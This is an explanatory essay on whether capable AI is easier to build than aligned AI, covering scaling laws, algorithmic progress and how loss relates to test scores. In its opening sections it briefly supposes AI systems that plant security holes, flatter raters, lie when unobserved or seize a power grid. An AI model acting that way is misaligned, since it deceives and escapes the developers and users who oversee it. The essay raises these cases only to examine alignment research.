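# Is capable AI easier to build than aligned AI, and does capability need more than lower loss?

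## The argument that capability is the easier problem, and the terms it uses

In AI research, capability means what a system can do when it tries, regardless of its goal. Alignment means that a system tries to do what its developers or users intend, even where nobody can check. A system can have one without the other. A chess program that tries to win but loses every game is aligned with its programmer's wishes but not very capable, while a program that writes excellent code but quietly leaves security holes in it, against its developers' wishes, is capable but misaligned. Researchers disagree about which property is harder to produce. If capability is easy and alignment is hard, developers will probably build very capable systems before they know how to align them.

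One argument that capability is easier starts from the way developers train modern systems. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a measured error, the loss. On this argument, developers can make AI more capable just by pushing that number down, and alignment offers them no number to push. It has four premises:

1. Progress in capability is lower loss for the same amount of computation, and developers achieve it by trying things and keeping whatever lowers the number.
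2. Lower loss brings the abilities that people mean by advanced capability, so nobody has to invent those abilities separately.
3. Alignment has no comparable number.
4. Lower loss does not supply alignment as a by-product.

The conclusion is that capability is the easier problem.

### Where the premises come from

The argument has no canonical statement. Several writers each supply a part of it, often while arguing for something else.

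The closest thing to a single source for this argument is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at Goodfire AI, a company that studies what goes on inside trained models. Its central claim is that general capabilities reduce almost any loss, but alignment does not. Training never works quite as its designers intend, because labels contain errors, code contains bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Capabilities mostly survive these problems. If the designers meant to train on weather data but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still learn something. The problems do more damage to values (premise 4), because they can lead training to favour the wrong ones. For instance, human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, so that a flattering model scores higher than a sincere one and training favours flattery.

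The post's claim that capability leads to lower loss is the converse of premise 2, which is that lower loss leads to capability. Similarly, everyone who understands calculus can pass the exam, but it takes a further argument to show that everyone who passes understands calculus. The post supplies part of that further argument for tasks with checkable answers. A system probably cannot do really well on hard mathematics without being good at mathematics, and even cheating a good checker takes some intelligence. This does not settle whether the same holds for predicting text.

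*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives the historical background for premise 1. Early AI researchers wanted a working theory of cognition and never got one. Most engineers today train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, with little ambition to understand minds. The essay presents this as bad news for alignment, but the history also supports the idea that capability can advance without a theory, as long as engineers can measure which changes worked.

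Premise 3 has support in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long pessimistic about alignment. One of its ten points is that current methods mostly let developers act on behavioural proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. Developers can't safely collect real examples of an AI killing people to train against, so they have to work indirectly. The rest of MIRI's case is about the power of general intelligence and the danger in very ambitious plans, and it does not depend on loss.

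An obvious objection to premise 3 is that developers can use an imperfect score and fix it whenever it fails. In the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more*, one reply is that whatever developers use to notice the failures then becomes the real feedback signal, and that this signal is also a poor proxy because people often cannot tell where a problem occurred, even in hindsight.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if there is no other easy route to alignment. Premises 3 and 4 rule out reaching alignment by trial and error against a numerical score, and getting it without separate effort. They don't rule out a theoretical insight, or a crude method that happens to work well enough. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect capability to be easier, but doesn't prove that it is.

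### Loss, compute and the two kinds of training

Loss is the average error a model makes on its training objective. For a language model, the objective is to predict text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

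$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th one. If the model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the negative logarithms would be about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. These add up to about 4.38, so the average is about 1.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that spread its probability evenly over about 4.3 tokens each time would get the same average.

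More than half of the total comes from the one token to which the model gave a low probability. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.2 and the other probabilities stayed the same, the loss would drop to about 1.23. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or for what a user would want, which is why premise 4 looks plausible at first. It also has no term for reasoning or planning, so premise 2 needs evidence from outside the formula.

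Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train or run a model. Premise 1 includes the words "for the same amount of computation" because a developer can usually lower the loss by using more compute, while a better method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. The relation between compute and loss is regular enough that researchers fit formulas to it.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model acts, something scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning tries to raise a reward, while pre-training tries to lower an error. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* uses "loss" loosely to cover both. Premise 1 fits pre-training most closely and applies to reinforcement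 learning only where the score is good.

### Three meanings of "easier"

People who call capability the easier problem may mean that it is easier to measure. They may mean that it is less likely to fail in new situations, so a model that acts smart in training keeps acting smart elsewhere. Or they may mean that capability research is easier to hand over to AI systems. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

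A skill can be easy to measure and still fail in a new situation. For example, a model trained on logarithm problems whose answers nearly all happen to begin with the digit 2 might learn to favor answers that begin with 2. Its score would be easy to compute, and excellent until the problems changed. Conversely, a model might learn to be honest in every situation, while its developers have no test that distinguishes it from a model that lies only when nobody can catch it.

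Whether a task can be measured and whether it can be automated are also separate questions. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* bases its argument on tasks that are "unsafe to verify". For example, whether a system would seize control of a real power grid if it had the chance has a clear yes or no answer, but no responsible developer would let an automated researcher collect a thousand such answers by trial and error. Conversely, an AI system might write sound legal or historical analysis that experts can judge by reading it, although nobody has a score for it.

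Premises 1 and 3 are about measurement. They are relevant to new situations only if the metric still measures the right thing there, and to automation only if AI researchers do best when they have a metric to improve. Both assumptions are reasonable guesses that need their own evidence.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* distinguishes the failure of good behaviour to carry over to new situations from the failure of trainers to recognise good behaviour during training. It suggests that a truly aligned model might not tell graders what they most want to hear, and might not work through endless mathematics problems without complaint. The graders would then mark it down even in the situations they were watching.

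Progress in the two fields is also hard to compare. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* concedes that research progress has no common scale, so saying that one field moves "as fast as" the other has no exact meaning. On its account, what matters is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. Because this depends on timing, they could be too late even if alignment took less work.

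### Why the line between capability and alignment is blurred

The same work often serves both capability and alignment, though the argument treats them as two problems. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* names as the most prominent case of alignment work that improves capability. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. Researchers promoted this as an alignment method. It made language models better behaved and also far more useful, because it trained them to answer the question rather than merely continue the text.

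That document defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and aligned with human values. Reliability belongs under both, because a coding assistant that stops calling functions that don't exist becomes both safer and more capable.

The forum question *Alignment and capabilities* supposes that alignment means a system does what its programmer intends. If the programmer of a chess system intends it to win, then a system that wins more often seems both more capable and more aligned. More computing power would also count as alignment progress, since GPT-4 gave users what they wanted more often than GPT-3 did.

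One reply in *Alignment and capabilities* denied that the distinction is fuzzy and reserved "alignment" for methods that continue to work after AI becomes much more capable than people and human organisations. By this definition, feedback training that works on today's systems counts as alignment only if it would also work on far more capable ones. The definition is clear, but nobody can yet observe whether any method meets it, so the definition itself assumes a good part of premise 3.

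Another answer to the same question distinguished alignment from capability by what the system is trying to do. A chess program that tries to win and fails is not misaligned, so winning more often adds only capability. According to this answer, if "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a company, alignment research becomes a small subset of capabilities research. Much capabilities research would still fall outside that subset, such as work on faster chips, better software libraries and new network designs. Solving some alignment problems might also bring no commercial reward until very late. Highly competent people without compassion show that a mind can plan, invent and do science with no inner tendency towards kindness, and a company could profit from an AI like that for as long as the AI stayed under control.

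This second answer seems more useful for testing the four premises because it does not settle in advance how hard alignment is. It also fits Richard Ngo's argument in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems and work badly as labels for research. A single experiment can change both properties, just as a new engine can change both a car's speed and its fuel consumption.

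Nielsen (2025) complains that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities, so working on alignment may shorten the time available to solve it. According to a reply to Ngo's post on the Alignment Forum, some approaches are still often enough to advance capability but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment, despite this overlap. If that is right, the argument that capability is the easier problem does not depend on a clean division between capability and alignment research.

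### Whether anyone knows which is easier

In one exchange between people who follow the field, a participant described capability and alignment as two research programmes running side by side, with capability as the easier technical problem and human extinction as the result if it is solved first. Another participant replied that nobody knows which is easier. They argued that Lord Kelvin, Einstein and Paul Ehrlich would have ranked many problems as easier than flight, nuclear energy and feeding the world, respectively, a few years before people achieved them.

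The examples show that experts can badly overrate a difficulty shortly before somebody overcomes it, but not that alignment is such a case. A defender of the argument in the same exchange made the contrary generalisation that engineering projects almost never go more smoothly than people expect at the start. Neither pattern is much evidence about one particular problem.

The defender also argued that evolution probably had little opportunity to add much specialised brain circuitry between other great apes and humans, so the step to general intelligence may not be very hard once the basic ingredients are there. Alignment research, meanwhile, looked underdeveloped. For these reasons, the defender thought it almost certain that alignment is harder than capability. But a field may be underdeveloped because it is young or neglected, so its state is weak evidence of how hard its problem is. The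 sceptic asked how anyone could rule out that alignment is easy and that fairly simple methods would suffice, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, combined with rudimentary inspection of their internals.

The defender conceded that the claim depended on how one made it precise, and that much of the pessimism came from a belief that people would mishandle even an easy technical problem if they had little time. The defender still held that ignorance does not justify even odds, because there seem to be more ways for alignment to be hard than easy. That intuition is difficult to test, since the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

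Another argument in the exchange was that solving alignment too early does no harm, while reaching advanced capability too early might, so someone who doesn't know which is easier still has a reason not to hurry capability. The sceptic accepted this and disputed only the factual claim that capability is easier. The two positions are compatible, so a good case for caution doesn't support premises 1 to 4.

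The sceptic opposed a ban on all AI experiments, doubting that anyone could solve alignment without them. A reply to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes a similar point about aviation. On one historian's account, the Wright brothers quickly solved the problem of control once they had a glider capable enough to practise on. If alignment is similar, it will lag behind capability even if it is no harder, because researchers cannot do the decisive experiments until capable systems exist. But the analogy fails on the point that matters most to pessimists, because the brothers could crash a glider, repair it and try again, while researchers might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful misaligned system.

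## How loss falls as compute grows

The trial and error in premise 1 works best if loss responds in a regular way to what developers can change. Researchers describe that response with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, the amount of training data and compute.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest with over 16 billion, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

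$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants the researchers estimated from their runs.

$E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor of human text would have. It is above zero because many different words could follow "She named her dog", and the predictor would have to spread its probability over them. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. These two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, but neither reaches zero.

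Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ operations. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. So a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

### A worked example

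Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With the constants they published, the predicted loss is:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

If a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly between the model and the dataset, each grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The two penalties fall to about 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.81, and a third to about 1.78. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. With these constants, it takes about a hundred times as much compute to halve the gap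 between Chinchilla's loss and the floor.

These differences look small because loss is logarithmic. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to probability spread evenly over about 6.9 tokens, a loss of 1.86 to about 6.5, and the floor to about 5.4.

Loss also depends on how a developer splits compute between parameters and training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla used fewer parameters and more text, which lowered the predicted loss by about 0.06 nats without extra training compute. That is most of the reduction that a tenfold increase in compute would give from Chinchilla onwards. This is the kind of progress that premise 1 describes.

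### How firm the constants are

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the formula without access to the original data. They recovered each trained model's size, compute and loss from the position and colour of its dot on a published chart. When they fitted the same formula to 240 of these models, they got different constants.

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with ten times the compute |
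|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

The difference had two causes. The original paper rounded its constants, and rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to spoil the fit. The original team also averaged the errors in their fitting procedure instead of adding them up, so the procedure stopped before finding the best values. One of that paper's lead authors confirmed the second mistake.

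The correction supports the paper's practical advice. The new constants imply that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70, which contradicts the paper's other two methods.

The correction also shows how uncertain the floor is. The two estimates of $E$ differ by about 0.13 nats, and a tenfold increase in compute would lower loss by less than that under either fit. Chinchilla was 0.25 nats above the floor according to one fit and 0.16 according to the other. So researchers can predict how much the next increase in compute will lower loss much better than they can predict how much further loss can fall in total.

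The shape of the formula is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on several collections of training runs. On one collection, the newer formula's error in extrapolating to other model sizes was about a third as large (0.47 against 1.48), but the two errors were nearly equal at the farthest extrapolation (2.32 against 2.46). A scaling law summarizes past runs well, but nobody has derived its constants from a theory of language or learning.

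Developers do not always want the lowest loss their training compute can achieve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio calls for, accepting a somewhat higher loss because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

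### Measuring better methods

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a new method needs than an old one to reach the same loss. If the old method needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs $5\times10^{23}$, the new method is twice as efficient.

Nobody can retrain every model of the past decade with every method, so researchers estimate the yearly gain statistically. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of test text. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the real model size and the real amount of data with "effective" ones that grow with the year $Y$ in which researchers published the model:

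$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

In this formula, a model from a later year performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. The best-fitting rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ show how fast methods improved, and the two gains multiply because compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of just under 3 each year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

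Other estimates are similar or higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 times a year based on falling prices. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The yearly savings they derived from it were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

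MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of a published capability index, the analysis fits a line over time to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly saving in compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the median saving across levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement was about 60 times. The analyst's forecast for the following year was lower, about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

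These figures measure different things, so the underlying rates of progress may be closer together than the figures are. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure is about loss and covers only pre-training. MIRI's figure is about test scores and includes everything developers do to a model after pre-training. It also measures catching up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to match a level that another has already reached. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought the figure too high for this kind of progress. Readers discussed reasons it might be too high, including that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on the tests and that test questions leak into training data over time.

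Premise 1 is about loss, so the estimate of about 3 times a year is the most relevant one. It shows that developers kept getting lower loss from the same compute for over a decade. But greater compute probably contributed more to the fall in loss than better methods did. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in their 2024 dataset to greater compute, and only 5% to 40% to better methods.

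### Where the savings came from

If developers improve AI by trying many things and keeping what works, one might expect the compute savings to come from many small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

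This is far below the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for roughly the past decade. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to a few improvements that save much more compute in large models than in small ones. The most important was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage with each other. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending this trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives a saving of about 352-fold.

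The other large gain, which they put at 3.7 times, came from replacing an earlier rule for splitting compute between parameters and data with the Chinchilla rule. Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6 times. The gains multiply to a total saving of about 3,360 times, and the two large ones account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate extrapolates very far from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to exactly how fast LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied, and it doesn't explain the factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. The finding that some savings grow with scale is better supported than any particular multiplier.

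If it is right, measured yearly rates of algorithmic progress come partly from growth in compute rather than from new methods. Suppose a developer trains the same improved type of transformer every year and only increases the compute. The improved type might always be twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison would show no yearly progress. Compared with an LSTM, though, its efficiency would seem to grow by about 63% a year with no change in method, because the gap between the two designs widens as compute grows.

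This counts partly against premise 1 and partly for it. A few ideas produced most of the improvement, so it is misleading to picture developers lowering the loss through endless small adjustments. But neither of the two big ideas required a theory of intelligence, and developers could see from the loss that each one worked.

Better data may also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better data quality, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

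This would be a problem for premise 1, because loss is a poor guide to which data to use. A developer could lower the training loss by replacing half the training text with copies of the same legal notice, which is very easy to predict, but the model would be worse. To compare two datasets fairly, a developer has to measure loss on some third text or test the models on tasks. Loss is a clear target only after someone has decided which text or tasks represent what they want the model to learn.

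### Whether lowering the loss is easy

Developers can train many small models to see what works, but at the largest scale they can usually afford to train a model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues noted. Their study included hundreds of small runs but only two comparable large ones, Gopher and Chinchilla. By their main estimate, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP to train with the best balance of parameters and data, which is more than 22,000 times the compute used for Gopher. No developer can run hundreds of experiments at that size.

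In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argues that most new algorithmic methods would not have appeared if computation had never become cheaper, because researchers found them through extensive trial and error that their papers leave out. This is hard to prove, since nobody can rerun the decade without the fall in computing prices. If this is true, researchers cannot treat algorithmic progress as a cheap substitute for compute.

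Developers mostly experiment on small models and hope the results carry over to large ones. For ordinary adjustments, they often do. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four newer components from a transformer, its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before, so a small test would have given a fair idea of the components' value. Small tests can mislead when an improvement's value depends on scale. A small test would have made the transformer look like a moderate improvement, and some methods may look harmful in small models but help in large ones. Developers could find such methods only by using a lot of compute on something that had failed its first test.

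Methods can also work at small scale and then fail at larger scale. Ho and colleagues mention that particular settings and ways of cutting text into tokens may lose their benefit as models grow. The most expensive known example is the rule that developers used before Chinchilla for splitting compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. This split was close to the best choice for models of the size they had tested, but it became steadily worse for larger ones. Many developers followed the general approach and trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters on only about 300 billion tokens.

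Small technical choices can also hide the value of a good method. During training, developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments they make to a model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that planning this reduction for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one noticeably raised the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which is one reason their earlier rule undervalued data. When the loss is disappointing, researchers often can't tell whether the method or the settings caused it.

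The amount of training text also limits how far loss can fall. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the published formula gives a loss of about 1.85 even for an infinitely large model, because its third term shrinks only with more text. Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between parameters and text, would bring the loss almost as low. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters about 216 trillion. They also suspected that more text would help only if it was of high quality. Their formula describes models trained on most of their text only once, so it does not show how much a developer could gain by reusing text many times.

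Lowering the loss therefore takes a lot of compute, and each further reduction takes more as the loss approaches the floor. This does not refute premise 1, which depends more on having a clear goal than on the work being easy. A developer with a clear goal can compare two methods, discard one, and justify spending more on the other. Without a clear goal, even a developer with unlimited money might not know which method to keep. Premise 1 supports the claim that capability is easier to measure than alignment, but gives much less support to the claim that it takes less effort.

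Before the Chinchilla rule, a mistaken rule for choosing model size led developers to use enormous amounts of compute inefficiently for about two years. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the rule was wrong and settled the question by training two models on $10^{21}$ FLOP each, one with the 4.74 billion parameters the old rule recommended and one with 2.80 billion. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

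## What lower loss says about what a model can do

Premise 2 holds that lower loss brings the abilities people mean by advanced capability. Lower loss directly gives a developer only a better predictor of text. Researchers have used both arguments and experiments to study whether a better predictor can also prove a theorem or repair a program.

### From prediction to understanding

The main argument for premise 2 is that predicting text very well requires understanding what produced it. For example, a model predicting the written record of a chess game can lower its loss a little by learning what chess notation looks like, and a little more by learning which moves are legal. To improve further, it has to work out which moves a strong player would choose, and for that it needs to know something about playing chess.

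Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that led to it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model could learn about these from text alone. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". Understanding is a vague word, but researchers can measure how well a model predicts.

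Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) adds in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "3233 = 53 × 61" can choose the two primes first and then multiply them, but a model that has seen only "3233 =" must find the factors. A model also has to predict an experiment's result from the description of the method, while the scientists learned the result by running the experiment. Human mistakes make the task harder too, because a person can make an error without effort, but a model has to predict which one. So the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and learning from human text does not by itself limit a model to human ability.

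Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is harder than being an actual human. One critic in the discussion accepted the broader conclusion but not this claim, because a task's difficulty depends on how well one has to do it. Predicting text well enough to function as a typical person is much easier than predicting it almost perfectly.

A bigger gap in the argument is that training doesn't necessarily produce every ability that would lower the loss. Factoring every number on the internet would lower it, but Yudkowsky concedes that GPT obviously won't be able to factor large ones.

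Models can also lower the loss without much understanding. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, points out that pre-training pushes models to memorise the internet, so they can recite esoteric facts and long scrambled codes. The training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with factual knowledge, so a lower loss may reflect better reasoning, more facts or both. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) considers a similar problem with compression, which is closely related to prediction. A program that makes .zip files compresses text but surely doesn't understand it. The paper argues that compression always reflects sensitivity to some kind of structure, but doesn't by itself show which kind.

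A system trained to predict may also learn to do other things in order to predict well, so its training task alone isn't enough to establish what it can do. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that, at the level of description where AI is a next-token predictor, people are predictors too, of their next sensation.

### The last sliver of loss

Even if a perfect predictor would be extremely capable, each improvement on the way there might add very little capability. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) accepted that loss would keep falling with more compute and data, that it might reach its lowest possible value, and that a model that had learned every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human capabilities. But nostalgebraist questioned whether models would get smarter fast enough to matter. Most of the abilities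 people care about might appear only with the last reduction in loss, which could be too small for researchers to distinguish from sampling noise. The essay argues only that enthusiasts had not ruled this out.

Some arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose that one token in a million is the decisive step in a hard proof, and that an improved model raises the probability of the right token there from 0.01 to 0.9. Its loss on that token falls by:

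$$\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.01 = \ln 90 \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

In this example, the model goes from almost always failing at the decisive step to almost always succeeding, but its average loss over a million tokens falls by only 0.0000045 nats. By the published Chinchilla formula, training with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by about 0.08 nats, nearly 18,000 times as much.

Such a change would also be hard to detect. If the two models' losses on individual tokens typically differ by about 0.5 nats in either direction, a researcher would need roughly 50 billion tokens of test text to distinguish an average difference of 0.0000045 nats from chance.

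This shows that average loss can barely change when ability improves a lot, but not that this usually happens. A model that reasons better should predict many tokens better, not just one in a million. Researchers can also measure loss on text where hard, decisive steps are common. If one token in a hundred were such a step, the same improvement would lower the loss by 0.045 nats, which is easy to detect.

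In 2021, enthusiasts answered the doubt by pointing out that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist questioned how much the tests of the time could show. Testers usually gave GPT-3 a written prompt with a few solved examples, so a higher score might mean the model was better at the task or only better at guessing which task they meant. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received further training on each task.

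Prompts can also make a model look less capable than it is. Predicting text includes predicting people's mistakes, so a model that could produce the right answer may give a wrong one when the prompt seems to be written by someone who would get it wrong.

### Loss and test scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested premise 2 more directly. They trained more than 30 models with the same basic design on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, split into tokens the same way. They varied only the number of parameters, from 300 million to 32 billion, and the amount of training text. Three of the models trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers tested these three about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions covering trivia, reading comprehension, common sense, examinations and math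 word problems.

Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the 12 test sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The correlation between loss and score on an English trivia test was −0.994, where −1 would put every point on a downward-sloping straight line.

Premise 2 predicts this, but only for models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues warn that researchers can't directly compare the losses of models with different training text or tokens.

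In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared models from different developers by how well they compress text. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, because arithmetic coding stores each token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/4 takes two bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 takes ten. The total number of bits is the model's total loss in different units. The researchers divided this total by the number of characters rather than tokens, because models split text into tokens differently.

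Researchers measured the bits per character of 31 models on web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, using the newest text available so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The overall correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Models with quite different designs and training data fell close to the same line.

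How well a model compressed web pages predicted its mathematics scores much less accurately than how well it compressed mathematics papers, and compression of code was a poor predictor of general knowledge. The researchers left one family of models, Qwen, out of the mathematics comparison because it had probably trained on some of the benchmark questions and scored higher than its compression predicted. They studied only base models, which have had pre-training but no later training, and excluded models too weak to show the relevant abilities. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the same relation should hold for code, since programming languages, unlike ordinary language, have strict formal rules.

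A correlation between loss and scores across finished models also doesn't show that lower loss caused the higher scores, because developers with more compute and better data probably improve both. Du and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because they controlled the training themselves.

### Sudden abilities

Du and colleagues saw no steady improvement on the other four sets of questions, which were examination questions and mathematical word problems, with one set of each in English and one in Chinese. Every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. On the English examination questions, which had four options each, accuracy stayed at around 25% until that point.

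In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and pointed out that nobody can predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a developer could forecast the next model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gives each right token the same probability and picks its tokens accordingly, its score depends on that probability as follows:

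| Probability of each right token | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The score barely changes between the first two rows, even though the loss nearly halves. It rises by 25 percentage points between the last two, where the loss falls by only about 0.05 nats. Scoring with partial credit would have shown steady progress throughout.

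Du and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring their exam questions with two continuous measures. The threshold remained when they used the probability the model gave to the correct option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but until their loss fell to about 2.2, the models did no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 1/4.

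The method of scoring explains some jumps but apparently not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that carefully chosen measures remove some of the irregularity but can't eliminate it. Even nostalgebraist, whose essay argued that language models almost never improve suddenly, later added a correction based on early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Those results included two tasks on which models improved smoothly with size and two on which they improved abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

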